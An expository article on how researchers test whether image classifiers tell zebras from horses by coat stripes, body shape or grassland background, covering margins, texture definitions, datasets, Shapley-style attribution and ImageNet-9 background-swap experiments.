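# Background or stripes: testing what an image classifier uses to tell a zebra from a horse

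## Zebras, horses and the cues in a photograph

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a label from a fixed list, such as zebra, tractor or teapot. Engineers usually build one by training a neural network on a large set of labelled photographs, adjusting its internal numbers step by step until its labels agree with the ones people supplied. Because training checks only the label, a network that labels zebras almost perfectly may be using the animal's coat, the shape of its body or the grassland where zebras usually stand. Its accuracy alone doesn't show which.

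A *cue* is a property of an image that a classifier could use to choose a label. A photograph of a plains zebra standing side-on in dry yellow grass, with two more zebras out of focus behind it, contains several cues. The most obvious is the striped coat. The outline might also be enough, although many other animals have a deep body on four thin legs. Colour helps somewhat, since few things in a photo collection are black and white and surrounded by yellow. The grass is another cue, and it fills more of the frame than the animal does. The blurred zebras add more stripes and legs.

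### From pixels to a label

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, that makes about 150,000 numbers. Much of the research on cues concerns convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which pass the grid through a long series of layers. Each layer slides small filters across the output of the layer before it and records how strongly every filter responds at every place. Filters in the early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and those in later layers to larger and more specific patterns. At the end the network condenses these responses into a list of features, *h*, and computes a weighted sum of them for every class *k*:

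$$z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$$

The result is the *logit*, the raw score of that class. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities, which are all positive and add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Dividing the zebra probability by the horse probability cancels the sum and leaves *e* raised to the power of the zebra logit minus the horse logit. That difference is the *zebra margin*. A margin of 0 means a tie, and a margin of 3 means that the network gives zebra about 20 times the probability of horse. The margin is better than the probability for comparing two animals. The zebra probability drops whenever a third class gains, so grass that raises the score for gazelle will lower the zebra probability even if the margin stays the same. Probabilities near one also change very little when the margin changes. With only two classes, a rise in the margin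 from 8 to 12 moves the zebra probability from 0.9997 to 0.99999.

Training uses the same quantities. For each photograph, the usual procedure computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct label, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. On a zebra photograph, the change to the zebra weights is proportional to (1 − *p*) × *h*, where *p* is the current zebra probability. Every feature active in the image therefore gains weight in proportion to its activity, whether it responds to stripes or to dry grass. On any other photograph, the change is proportional to −*p* × *h*, so training on a horse on the same dry grass removes some of the weight added to the grass features. If the training set contains few such horses, most of the added weight remains. However, the grass features gain little more weight once the stripes alone bring *p* close to one, because 1 −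 *p* is then tiny.

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) point out in *Noise or Signal* that a model can improve its score by using any correlation between images and labels that generalises. The test photographs usually come from the same sources as the training photographs, so a correlation between zebras and grass will hold in both, and a good test score doesn't show whether the model relies on it. A model that does is more likely to misclassify a zebra in a different setting, such as a concrete zoo enclosure.

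### Why the horse is the comparison

Photographs of a zebra and a teapot differ in nearly every way, so telling them apart is a poor test of which cue a classifier uses. Zebras and horses belong to the same genus and have nearly the same build. A zebra's mane stands upright and its tail has long hair only at the end, but the outlines of the two animals are mostly alike. Photographs of them therefore differ mainly in the coat and the background.

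In ordinary photographs, coat and setting change together. People photograph zebras on African grassland and horses in paddocks, stables and show rings, often with a rider or a fence in the frame. A typical collection therefore has many striped animals on savanna and many plain-coated animals in paddocks, but few examples of the opposite pairings. A classifier that used only the stripes and one that used only the setting would both label most of these images correctly. They would differ only on the rare combinations, such as a zebra in a paddock or a horse on the savanna.

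### Background, texture and shape

The *background* is everything in the image outside the outline of the labelled animal. *Texture* and *shape* are kinds of pattern that occur both inside and outside that outline. In the background, for example, dry grass is a texture and a fence post is a shape. Swapping the savanna for a car park changes the background's texture and shape at once, so a finding that a network uses the background doesn't show whether it uses the texture there.

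*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) defines texture as an image region with "spatially stationary statistics", a definition taken from earlier work by Leon Gatys and colleagues. We can test a zebra's flank for this by sliding a small window along it and recording averages inside the window, such as the mean brightness and the share of edges running in each direction. If the averages hardly change, the region is stationary and counts as texture. The result depends heavily on the size of the window. A window narrower than a stripe alternates between black and white as it moves, while one that covers five or six stripes gives much the same averages all along the flank.

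Geirhos and colleagues count many objects together as a texture, even though each one has its own shape. For man-made objects, they used photographs filled with copies of the object, such as bottles side by side, as texture images. For animals, they typically used patches of skin or fur that fill the whole frame. They define shape as the set of contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form. This includes the silhouette, or outer boundary, as well as lines inside it, such as the edge of the jaw or the fold where the foreleg meets the chest.

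Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, describe texture as repetitive patterns, high-frequency local variation and fine surface detail. They define shape as structural contours and spatial arrangement, and distinguish the global shape of an object's outline from the local shape of its parts. They treat colour as a separate cue. This suits zebras fairly well, because converting a photograph to greyscale removes the yellow of the grass and the brown of a horse but leaves the stripes almost unchanged.

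The two definitions of texture agree on grass and most fur, but they can disagree on zebra stripes, because Burgert and colleagues also measure texture in ways that depend on how large the stripes are in the frame. One measure is the average variance of brightness inside squares 11 pixels on a side. Another is the share of the image's energy at spatial frequencies above 11 cycles, or roughly one repeat every 20 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide. If a zebra fills the frame from nose to tail and shows 25 dark stripes, the pattern repeats about every 9 pixels, a frequency well above the cut-off. If the photographer moves in until six dark stripes of the flank fill the same frame, the pattern repeats about every 37 pixels. Many of the small squares then fall wholly inside one stripe, and the coat contributes little to either measure apart from the sharp edges of its stripes. Under the stationarity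 definition, the coat is still a texture in both photographs, provided that the window grows with the stripes.

Broad stripes that drop out of the texture measure count towards shape instead. Burgert and colleagues judge how well an altered image preserves shape by comparing its edges with those of the original, and an edge detector responds to the border of a stripe just as it responds to the border of a leg. Counting stripes as shape is arguably reasonable, because they bend around the barrel of the body, slant across the rump and close into narrow rings on the legs. Their contours therefore carry some information about three-dimensional form, and a patch of rings suggests a leg even without the leg's outline. Because the pattern changes across the body, the coat as a whole is only roughly stationary, although any one patch of flank comes close.

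A workable convention is to call stripes "texture" when the region under test contains several of them, and to use "shape" for the contours of the body and the arrangement of its parts. Local shape then means the individual shapes of the ears, muzzle, mane and legs, and global shape means the whole outline. This convention works for ordinary side-on photographs but not for extreme close-ups, which an experimenter would do better to leave out.

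If an image's label refers to the zebra in front, a second zebra behind it counts as background, even though it has a striped coat and a zebra's outline. A network that still gets the right answer after the front animal is cut out may be using the second one, so the result does not show that the network relies on grassland. Xiao and colleagues ran into this problem with dogs. They kept only images with exactly one annotated box, but an annotator may have boxed only one of two dogs. They therefore checked their background-only test images by hand and removed those in which an animal of the class was still visible. They did not do the same for the training images. A large herd raises a further difficulty, because a frame packed with zebras is a texture in the same sense as a frame packed with bottles.

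**Grass in front of the legs** hides part of the animal, so the grass pixels lie outside the animal's visible outline and belong to the background. Whether an experiment treats them that way depends on how the experimenter separates the animal from the background. For some of their background-only images, Xiao and colleagues covered the whole rectangular box around the object, which also removes the grass between the legs and in front of them. To paste objects onto new backgrounds, they used GrabCut, an algorithm that estimates which pixels belong to the object, and they discarded cut-outs from the test set that still contained much of the old background. They would probably have kept a cut-out with only a few blades of grass across a leg.

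**A zebra-skin rug** has the texture of a zebra but almost none of the shape. A picture of one also has no background in the defined sense, because it contains no animal to have an outline. The rug resembles the skin-and-fur patches of Geirhos and colleagues. ResNet-50, a standard network, labelled their close-up of elephant hide "Indian elephant" with a probability of 81.4 per cent. Whether "zebra" is a wrong answer for the rug depends partly on the list of labels. ImageNet, the photograph collection on which researchers trained most of these networks, has a class for prayer rugs but none for animal hides. The rug can therefore fairly test whether the coat alone is enough for the label, but it is a poor item for an accuracy test.

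A horse in a striped blanket is a difficult case for the definition of background. It is more useful to count whatever the animal wears as inside its outline, while treating blanket and coat as separate cues, even though a strict reading would make the blanket background because it hides the horse just as the grass does. The blanket is a texture on both definitions, but its stripes run straight and stop at the neck, whereas a zebra's continue over the face and down the legs. If a network labels this horse a zebra, then stripes of a fairly general kind are enough to override the rest of the animal. The label "horse" is harder to interpret, because the network may be using the bare head and legs, or its filters may respond only to stripes that curve and fork as a zebra's do.

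### Which datasets contain both animals

| Dataset | Number of classes | Zebra | Horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 1,000 | yes | yes, as "sorrel" |
| COCO | 80 | yes | yes |
| Animals with Attributes 2 | 50 | yes | yes |
| Cue-conflict set | 16 | no | no |
| ImageNet-9 | 9 | no | no |

ImageNet-1k, the version of ImageNet that most researchers use, has 1,281,167 training photographs and 50,000 for validation. In the class list in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet*, zebra is number 340, and no class is named simply "horse". Number 339 is "sorrel", which is also the name of a plant, but a University of Maryland index of the classes gives it as "Common Sorrel Horse". On a standard ImageNet network, then, the zebra margin is logit 340 minus logit 339. Sorrel is a reddish-brown coat colour, so colour is a confound in this pair. Another class, number 603, is "horse cart", and training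 lowers the sorrel score on those photographs even though a horse may be clearly visible. Each class has only fifty validation images, so a measured accuracy of 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way.

COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, has horse and zebra classes and supplies a traced outline for each object, which the definition of background requires. Animals with Attributes 2 is a set of 37,322 animal photographs that ISTA (2017), a research institute in Austria, collected from Flickr and other public sources. Its 50 classes, listed in galilai-group's documentation, include both animals. Each class also has 85 attribute values, which cover colour and habitat, according to TIB's *Animals with Attributes 2 dataset* page. These values describe the class rather than the individual photograph, so an experimenter cannot use them to determine whether a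 particular zebra is standing on grass.

Neither of the two best-known tests of cue use has a category for zebras or horses. Geirhos and colleagues built their cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, from sixteen categories. Five are animals (dog, cat, bird, bear and elephant), and the rest are vehicles and household objects. The networks they tested had a zebra output, but it belongs to none of the sixteen categories, so it could not contribute to any answer they scored. Burgert and colleagues used the same categories when they compared networks with people. The nine classes of ImageNet-9, which Xiao and colleagues made for testing backgrounds, are dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. Together these cover 370 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes but include no grazing animals. Some of the vehicle images may still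 show horses, since "horse cart" is probably one of the 42 classes under vehicle.

Anyone who cites the cue-conflict results as proof that networks recognise zebras by their stripes is thus extrapolating from five kinds of animal and eleven kinds of man-made object. They may well be right, since few animals have a coat as distinctive as a zebra's, but the experiment did not test it. ImageNet-9 is an even weaker guide because its classes are broad. Water and sky help a great deal in telling a fish from a bird, whereas zebras and horses both stand on grass. Averages across classes can also mislead, as a test by Burgert and colleagues shows. The test weakens one cue at a time, and when they extended it to all 1,000 ImageNet classes, most classes depended more on local shape than on texture. But they named zebra among the outliers with unusually low reliance on local shape, along with corn, stone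 wall and spider's web.

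## What it means for a classifier to rely on a cue

"The network relies on the stripes" can mean at least five different things, and writers often cite evidence for one as proof of another. Each meaning can be stated as a claim about how changing the image affects an output.

### Five claims about the same cue

The weakest claim is that the stripes are *readable* from the network's activations. To test it, an experimenter records the activations for striped and unstriped versions of the same photographs and trains a much simpler classifier, called a probe, to tell the two sets apart. The probe's output has to differ between the two versions, but the network's own label may stay the same. A network could detect stripes in an early layer and give them no weight in any class score, and the probe would still succeed. In their review of earlier work, Burgert and colleagues note that the deeper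 layers of CNNs contain shape features that the networks don't consistently use in classification.

The output is *sensitive* to the stripes if changing only the stripes changes the output. Here, "reliance" on its own means sensitivity. Sensitivity comes in degrees. If painting out the stripes lowers the zebra margin from 12 to 9, the network is sensitive to them, even though it still labels the image a zebra.

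Stripes are *necessary* for the label on a particular photograph if removing only the stripes makes the network stop labelling it "zebra". They are *sufficient* if the network still labels it "zebra" when everything except the stripes changes. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) measures both using rates. Its necessity score is the fraction of attempts in which changing one feature alone flips the output. For sufficiency, the method holds that feature fixed, searches for changes to the others that flip the output, and compares the success rate with that of a search that can change any feature. If the search fails much more often with the stripes fixed, the stripes are close to sufficient.

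Finally, a cue *wins* a conflict if the network chooses the class that cue indicates when another cue indicates a different class. A losing cue may still be sufficient when no other cue conflicts with it. For example, a network might recognise a cat from its outline and an elephant from a patch of hide, but it can give only one label to a cat-shaped piece of elephant hide. Burgert and colleagues argue that a cue may win because it is more salient, and that a network may depend heavily on a cue in natural images even though that cue loses in a conflict.

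### Four classifiers with the same perfect score

Suppose that photographs differ only in stripes, S, and grassland, G, each 1 if present and 0 if absent. Ordinary photographs show zebras at (1,1) and horses at (0,0), with S written first. Four simple classifiers fit them:

| Answers "zebra" if it finds | Zebra on grassland (1,1) | Horse in a paddock (0,0) | Zebra in a paddock (1,0) | Horse on grassland (0,1) |
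|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes only | zebra | horse | zebra | horse |
| Grassland only | zebra | horse | horse | zebra |
| Either | zebra | horse | zebra | zebra |
| Both | zebra | horse | horse | horse |

All four score 100 per cent on ordinary photographs. A larger test set of the same kind wouldn't help.

The "stripes only" and "either" classifiers label the zebra in a paddock a zebra, while "grassland only" and "both" label it a horse. The "grassland only" and "either" classifiers label the horse on grassland a zebra, while "stripes only" and "both" label it a horse. An experimenter therefore needs the two photographs to tell all four classifiers apart. One who tests only zebras in zoo enclosures may find perfect accuracy and conclude that the network ignores the background, when it is an "either" classifier that would call any horse on the savanna a zebra.

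We also have to keep the two results separate, because a pooled score can't distinguish "either" from "both". If we pool the new photographs and score them against the true labels, "stripes only" gets 100 per cent and "grassland only" gets 0, but "either" and "both" each get 50. This is because "either" mislabels the horse and "both" mislabels the zebra.

Real examples of the missing combinations are scarce, but an experimenter can make a (0,1) image by editing a zebra photograph. *Biting fly vision and zebra stripes* (2026), which is about insect eyes rather than classifiers, describes 28 pairs of images made this way. In one copy of each pair, a uniform grey of matching local brightness covers the stripes, while the outline, lighting and background stay the same. It is debatable whether such an animal should count as a horse or as a zebra without stripes, so it is better to record how the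 margin changes than to mark the classifier's answer right or wrong.

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained networks on simple drawn objects whose colour, shape, size and orientation each predicted the label perfectly, then tested them on the combinations missing from training. For each cue, they computed the share of all combinations on which the network's label matched that cue. Three very different kinds of network followed colour almost every time. In two of them, the scores for the other cues fell to a third, which is chance with three classes. When the researchers removed colour from the cues that predicted the label, the networks followed size most.

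This measure again gives the same result for two of the four toy classifiers, "either" and "both", at 75 per cent for stripes and 75 per cent for grassland. Scimeca and colleagues also encountered a cue they hadn't labelled. On photographs of faces, none of their three labelled cues (age, gender and ethnicity) fully explained the networks' perfect score on the training combinations. A zebra test that varies only coat and grassland could likewise miss a network's use of the upright mane.

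### Shares of credit

It is tempting to summarise reliance as a split, such as 70 per cent stripes and 30 per cent grassland. The usual way to calculate one is the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory that starts with every cue absent, adds the cues one at a time, and credits each with the change in output when it arrives. The credit is then an average over every possible order. Let *f*(S,G) be 1 for the answer "zebra" and 0 for "horse". With two cues there are only two orders, so the share for stripes is

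$$\phi_S = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[f(1,0) - f(0,0)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[f(1,1) - f(0,1)]$$

The first bracket is the effect of adding stripes to a horse in a paddock, and the second is the effect of adding them to a horse on grassland. For "either", the first bracket is 1 and the second is 0, because the answer on grassland is already "zebra" without stripes. For "both", the first is 0 and the second is 1. The share for stripes is 0.5 in each case, and the same calculation gives grassland 0.5.

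Other ways of averaging give the same result if they satisfy two of the axioms that define the Shapley value. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) lists these axioms. One requires the credits to add up to the total change in output, which is 1 here, and the other requires cues with interchangeable roles to get equal credit. Stripes and grassland are interchangeable in "either" and also in "both", so each cue must get a credit of 0.5 in each case.

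What the split leaves out is how the cues combine. In "either" they are redundant, since each does the whole job alone. In "both" neither does anything without the other, a relation known as synergy. With two attributes, according to *Quantifying redundancies and synergies with measures of inequality* (2024), each Shapley value equals the attribute's unique contribution plus half of the redundancy and half of the synergy, so the value alone can't distinguish one from the other. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) makes the same point about larger sets of features and recommends reporting interaction values as well. For two cues, the interaction is the effect of stripes with grassland present minus their effect with grassland absent:

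$$I = [f(1,1) - f(0,1)] - [f(1,0) - f(0,0)]$$

| Toy classifier | Stripes necessary at (1,1)? | Stripes sufficient? | Winner when the cues conflict | Share for stripes | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes only | yes | yes | stripes | 1 | 0 |
| Grassland only | no | no | grassland | 0 | 0 |
| Either | no | yes | neither | 0.5 | −1 |
| Both | yes | no | neither | 0.5 | +1 |

The interaction separates "either" from "both" when the output is a label, but it may not when the output is the zebra margin. Take a network whose margin is 4S + 4G − 2. The margin is −2 when neither cue is present, 2 when one is and 6 when both are, so the network behaves like "either". If the constant is −6 instead, the margins become −6, −2, −2 and 2, and the network behaves like "both". In these two networks, each cue adds exactly 4, so the shares are equal and the interaction is zero. The safest report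 is therefore the four margins, from which a reader can work out the labels, the shares and the interaction. The section "A crossed test of coat and background" covers how to estimate the margins from real images.

### "Accuracy fell when the background changed"

When a model's accuracy falls after the background changes, people often conclude that the model relied on the background. That conclusion depends on several premises. The experiments by Xiao and colleagues, who anticipated some of the objections, are a good place to check them.

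The first premise is that the edit changed only the background. But cutting out an animal and pasting it elsewhere also leaves rough edges and may remove part of an ear or a leg. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classified 96.2 per cent of Xiao and colleagues' original images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 82.3 per cent when they pasted the objects onto different backgrounds from the same class, and to 76.3 per cent when the backgrounds came from random classes. Since 13.9 points of the 19.9-point fall occurred even when the kind of background still matched, Xiao and colleagues attribute only the remaining 6 points to the change in background class. They call this difference the background gap.

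The network must also have failed because it lost the old background, rather than because the new one misled it. A new background is rarely neutral. If a zebra pasted into a stable becomes a "horse", the network may have needed the savanna, or it may have taken the stable as evidence for a horse without needing the savanna. The output is sensitive to the background in both cases, but savanna is necessary only in the first. The two are easiest to confuse when the experimenter picks backgrounds for their effect. Xiao and colleagues found that for 87.5 per cent of their foregrounds, at least one background could make the classifier answer with the background's class. This shows how easily a carefully chosen scene can mislead the network, but provides little evidence of how often the network needs the scene in an ordinary photograph.

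Accuracy doesn't measure the size of a cue's effect, because it changes only when a label changes. A new background could lower the zebra margin from 9 to 1 on every image without changing accuracy, while a drop from 0.2 to −0.2 on a set of blurred, borderline zebras would reduce accuracy to zero. Unchanged accuracy therefore doesn't show that the network ignores the background. The "either" classifier, for example, still labels every zebra correctly when the grassland disappears. "What heat maps of important pixels can show" covers a published critique of accuracy as a proxy for background use.

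Finally, the argument draws a conclusion about "the model" from an average. A six-point gap might come from a small minority of images that depend entirely on their backgrounds, or from a slight effect on every image that changes the answer only in borderline cases. Xiao and colleagues compared the network's answers for each image on the full photograph, on the object against a random background, and on the background alone. For a network trained on their nine classes, they conclude that about 35 per cent of images need the background. This total combines two groups. In one, the network was right on the background alone but wrong on the object against a random background, much like "grassland only". In the other, it was right only on the full photograph, as with "both".

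The 35 per cent may be too high, because the objects were tested on random backgrounds rather than alone, and the network might have classified some of these images correctly against plain grey. Xiao and colleagues' "BG Irrelevant" category includes every image that the network classified correctly both in full and on a random background, whether or not the background alone would also have been enough. The category therefore mixes "stripes only" with "either", and "irrelevant" means only that the network didn't need the background.

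The results show only that the classifier's label was sensitive to the class of the background in these edited images, and how sensitive it was depends on which backgrounds the experimenter chose.

### How well a cue predicts and how easily a network learns it

The four toy classifiers fit the training photographs equally well, so something other than fit must determine which one training produces. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties of a cue. Its *predictivity* is how often it gives the right label in the training set. Anyone with labels for the cue can calculate this without a network, for example by counting the zebras that stand on grassland. Its *availability* is how easily a network can extract the cue from the image and use it.

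Hermann and colleagues generated artificial data with two cues so that they could vary how available each cue was independently of how predictive it was. They made one cue more available by amplifying its signal, or made the other less available by passing it through layers of nonlinear transformation. They then compared each trained network with a statistically optimal classifier. Some use of a secondary cue is sensible when it carries real information, so only use beyond the optimal classifier's counts as bias. When the cues were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the more available one. With enough amplification, they could rely more on a cue even when it was less predictive than the other. In images of a circle and a square whose colours carried the information, making the circle four times as large was enough to bias a ResNet-18 towards it, even when the square was the better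 predictor.

They found a similar effect in Waterbirds, a set of photographs of birds pasted onto land or water scenes. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or turning the background grey during training made networks more likely to classify by the bird when the bird and background pointed to different labels. These changes did not alter the background's predictivity, so the result supports treating availability as a separate influence. They also derived the effect mathematically for a simplified two-layer network. With ReLU units, which set negative values to zero, the network was always biased towards the more available of two equally predictive cues, but a purely linear network had no such bias.

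An earlier experiment, *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019), had supported the same conclusion. When a low-level and a high-level cue were equally present, networks favoured the low-level one, which took fewer passes through the training data to learn. Adding false patterns to the low-level cue led the networks to use the high-level cue as well.

Availability is much harder to define and measure than predictivity. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, lists rival accounts of what makes a feature simple for a network: having a decision boundary with few straight pieces, having low spatial frequency, being learnable with few parameters, or being easy to read from the activations before training. Paren's experiments use artificial puzzles in which longer strings of bits make a feature harder to learn. Transformers, the architecture behind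 most language models, coped better with noisy features but struggled with complex ones, while simple fully connected networks did the opposite. This suggests that a cue may be easy for one architecture and hard for another, although the two kinds of network also differed greatly in size, which weakens the comparison. Availability also can't always be measured separately from predictivity. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), the measured availability of a cue rose as its correlation with the true label rose.

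On most of these accounts, stripes should be easy for a classifier to detect. The contrast between black and white produces strong responses in edge filters, and the pattern repeats many times across the body, which is amplification in Hermann and colleagues' sense. A small filter can detect a few stripes anywhere on the flank, whereas recognising the outline requires combining a head, a back and four legs from distant parts of the image. The exception is the account on which low spatial frequency makes a cue easier to detect, because narrow stripes have a high spatial frequency.

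In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) trained networks on ten ImageNet classes. Zebra photographs had more energy at middle and high frequencies than photographs of the other classes, and during the first 1,200 training steps a ResNet-18 was generally more precise on "zebra" than on the rest. In their artificial data, networks also quickly learned a class made up only of the highest frequencies, so early learning depended on how distinctive the frequencies were rather than how low. The trained network confidently labelled a person in zebra-print clothes "zebra", which suggests that the pattern can be sufficient without the animal's shape. It also labelled a horse "ox", but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because the ten classes included ox but not horse, and "ox" was arguably the best answer available.

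What a network learns early in training doesn't determine what it uses once trained. Wang and colleagues tested three networks trained on the same photographs, keeping only the 5 per cent of frequencies that mattered most to each network's zebra answers. ResNet-18 still recognised 80 per cent of zebras, but the larger ResNet-50 recognised only 16 per cent and VGG16 only 6 per cent. In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) tested all 1,000 ImageNet classes and again found some that networks could recognise from a small set of frequencies, mostly ones that correspond to textures. These frequencies helped the networks on new test sets that preserved texture but hurt them on drawings and other renditions.

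In a photograph of a distant herd, grassland may fill nine tenths of the frame while the stripes blur into grey. Grassland is a poorer predictor than stripes, but at that distance its size may make it much more available. If a training set contains both close portraits and distant herds, a network could learn to use stripes in the portraits and grassland in the herds. A single figure for its reliance on either cue would then average over both cases.

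## Measuring reliance on the background

To measure how much a classifier relies on the background, experimenters delete the animal, delete the background, or move the animal to another background. For a zebra on the savanna, these edits could produce an empty savanna, a zebra on plain black, and a zebra in a stable.

If the network still labels the empty savanna "zebra", the background is sufficient for that label when no animal is present. This doesn't show that the background would outweigh an animal's features. A classifier has to output some label from its list, so a faint association between grassland and zebras can determine the label when the image contains little else. The same network might label a horse on that savanna correctly.

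When the zebra is shown on black, the loss of accuracy reflects how much the network relied on the background, but also any harm from the cut-out's rough edge and from using a kind of image that is rare in training. Moving the zebra to a stable comes closest to the failures people worry about in practice, but it removes the savanna and may also push the network towards "horse".

### ImageNet-9 and the background gap

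The standard toolkit comes from Xiao and colleagues, who made seven edited versions of their ImageNet-9 photographs. The last column of the table below shows the accuracy of a ResNet-50 they trained on a larger collection of ImageNet photographs from the same nine classes. Random guessing would score 11.1 per cent.

| Version | Object's place | Rest of the image | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
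| Original | object | unchanged | 96.3 |
| Mixed-Same | object | background from the same class | 89.9 |
| Only-FG | object | black | 84.1 |
| Mixed-Rand | object | background from a random class | 75.6 |
| Mixed-Next | object | background from the next class on the list | 71.2 |
| No-FG | black silhouette | unchanged | 55.8 |
| Only-BG-T | rectangle filled with background | unchanged | 43.6 |
| Only-BG-B | black rectangle | unchanged | 34.0 |

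For Only-BG-T, Xiao and colleagues took the largest strip of background outside the object's bounding box, repeated it until it covered a whole image, and used the result to fill the box. They avoided neural networks that paint in missing regions, because such a network may have learned to fill a hole in a picture of a flower with an insect.

No-FG is a poor test of the background because the silhouette keeps the object's outline, including a zebra's ears and legs. The score for No-FG is 21.8 points higher than for Only-BG-B, but part of that difference arises because a rectangle hides more of the background than a silhouette does. The rectangle also provides some information about the object. A network trained only on objects against black scored about 23 per cent on background-only images, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to the size of the box. Box size would be less informative for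 zebras and horses, which have similar proportions.

The background gap is the difference between two of the mixed versions:

$$\text{background gap} = A_{\text{Mixed-Same}} - A_{\text{Mixed-Rand}}$$

Here *A* is the accuracy on each version. Both versions contain pasted objects with rough edges and traces of the old background, so the effects of these faults largely cancel out of the gap in accuracy, which is 14.3 points for the network in the table.

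The Only-FG score helps separate how much of the gap comes from the right background raising accuracy and how much from a random one lowering it. If a black background is neutral, a background of the right class raises accuracy by 5.8 points and a random one lowers it by 8.5, so misleading backgrounds account for more than half of the gap. Black probably isn't quite neutral, since few photographs have a pure black background. If black itself lowers accuracy, the right background helps by less than 5.8 points and a random one hurts by more than 8.5.

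A background drawn from a random class will sometimes come from the animal's own class. With nine classes this should happen about once in nine draws, which makes the gap slightly too small. With only zebras and horses it would happen half the time and hide half the effect, so a two-class experiment should always use the other animal's background, as Mixed-Next does.

Xiao and colleagues trained the same architecture on each version of the images, so the gap can be checked on networks whose reliance on the background is roughly known in advance. The gap is 28.7 points for a network trained on Only-BG-T, which contains only backgrounds, 20.2 for one trained on the same number of ordinary photographs, and −0.2 for one trained on Mixed-Rand, where the background carries no information about the label. The gap therefore ranks the three networks in the expected order. However, the Mixed-Rand network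 was less accurate on ordinary photographs, at 73.2 per cent against 86.0 for the network trained on them.

The network trained on Only-BG-T also labelled 49 per cent of the original photographs correctly, which shows how predictive the backgrounds are, in Hermann and colleagues' sense of the word. But how much ordinarily trained networks use the backgrounds varies a good deal. Networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes had gaps of 6 to 14 points, compared with 13 to 22 for those trained on the nine broad classes. The ResNet-50 trained on 1,000 classes had a gap of 6.0 points and an accuracy of 17.8 per cent on Only-BG-T, compared with 14.3 points and 43.6 per cent for the one trained on nine.

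Xiao and colleagues tested two explanations for the difference. Splitting nine classes into 144 finer ones reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and adding training photographs hardly changed it. They leave the difference unexplained. A small network trained to separate zebras from horses may therefore depend on the background more than a standard ImageNet network does.

More accurate ImageNet networks tended to score higher on backgrounds alone and to have smaller gaps. MobileNetV3, a small network, scored 15.7 per cent on Only-BG-T with a gap of 13.6 points, while ResNet-50 scored 17.8 per cent with a gap of 6.0. A network can learn to associate zebras with grassland and still classify by the animal whenever one is in the picture. The background-only score alone would make the more accurate network appear to rely more on the background.

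### The worst background and the best crop

The gap is an average over randomly chosen backgrounds. Xiao and colleagues also searched for the backgrounds that fooled a network most often. The most effective background from an insect photograph made the network classify 52 per cent of the non-insect objects as insects. Most of the other insect backgrounds fooled it far less often, but 66.6 per cent of the objects had at least one insect background that fooled it. Allowing backgrounds from every class raises the figure to the 87.5 per cent mentioned earlier.

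These percentages grow with the number of backgrounds the experimenter tries. Misleading backgrounds did much less harm in unedited photographs. A network trained on ImageNet-9 gave only about 3 per cent of full photographs the same wrong label as the background alone, despite recognising the object on a random background.

Choosing the best of many crops has the opposite effect, inflating the score. In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) resized each photograph to 36 scales and took nine crops at each, giving 324 versions. They counted a photograph as correct if the network labelled any version correctly, which raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 75.75 to 96.78 per cent.

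Such a score is an upper bound, because only someone who already knows the label can pick the successful crop from the 324. With 1,000 classes, 324 different guesses would include the right label 32.4 per cent of the time, the baseline that Taesiri and colleagues use. If the guesses were random and independent, some would repeat, and the rate would be about 28 per cent. Chance explains little of the ResNet-50 result, since the 36 most useful crops alone gave 94.46 per cent, against a baseline of 3.6 per cent.

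The rule matters a great deal for backgrounds. If a network labelled 45 per cent of background-only images correctly with the best of 324 crops, that would be less than one and a half times the baseline for 324 guesses, whereas 45 per cent from a single crop would be 450 times the baseline for one guess. The best-crop figure would show that 45 per cent of the backgrounds contain some patch that can produce the right label at some magnification, but not that the network uses that patch when it receives the whole photograph once, as classifiers normally do.

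### From matching scenes to remote ones

In ImageNet-9, a background is either right or wrong for the object. A zebra pasted among gazelles and a zebra pasted into a living room both have the wrong background, although the first is much less strange. *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) replaces the two categories with a scale. Its dataset, ImageNet-OOC1k, has 1,137 backgrounds from ImageNet's validation photographs and a library of 12,321 cut-out objects from 918 classes.

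They used an inpainting network, the kind of tool that Xiao and colleagues avoided, to fill the holes where the objects had been. Fully automatic filling had often left repeated textures or pieces of the object, so a person selected the region to remove, repeated the process when necessary and kept only backgrounds that passed inspection.

The scale is built from the classifiers' own weights. In the notation used earlier, $w_k$ is the list of weights that turns a network's features into the logit for class *k*. For classes *i* and *j*, Bersch and colleagues computed

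$$D_{ij} = 1 - \frac{w_i \cdot w_j}{\lVert w_i\rVert\,\lVert w_j\rVert}$$

The distance is zero when the two lists of weights point in the same direction and one when they are at right angles. Bersch and colleagues put the distances from ten networks on a common scale and averaged them. For each background, they then ranked the classes from nearest to farthest by their distance from the class of the object originally there. On a savanna taken from a zebra photograph, a class whose weights resemble those for zebra has a low rank.

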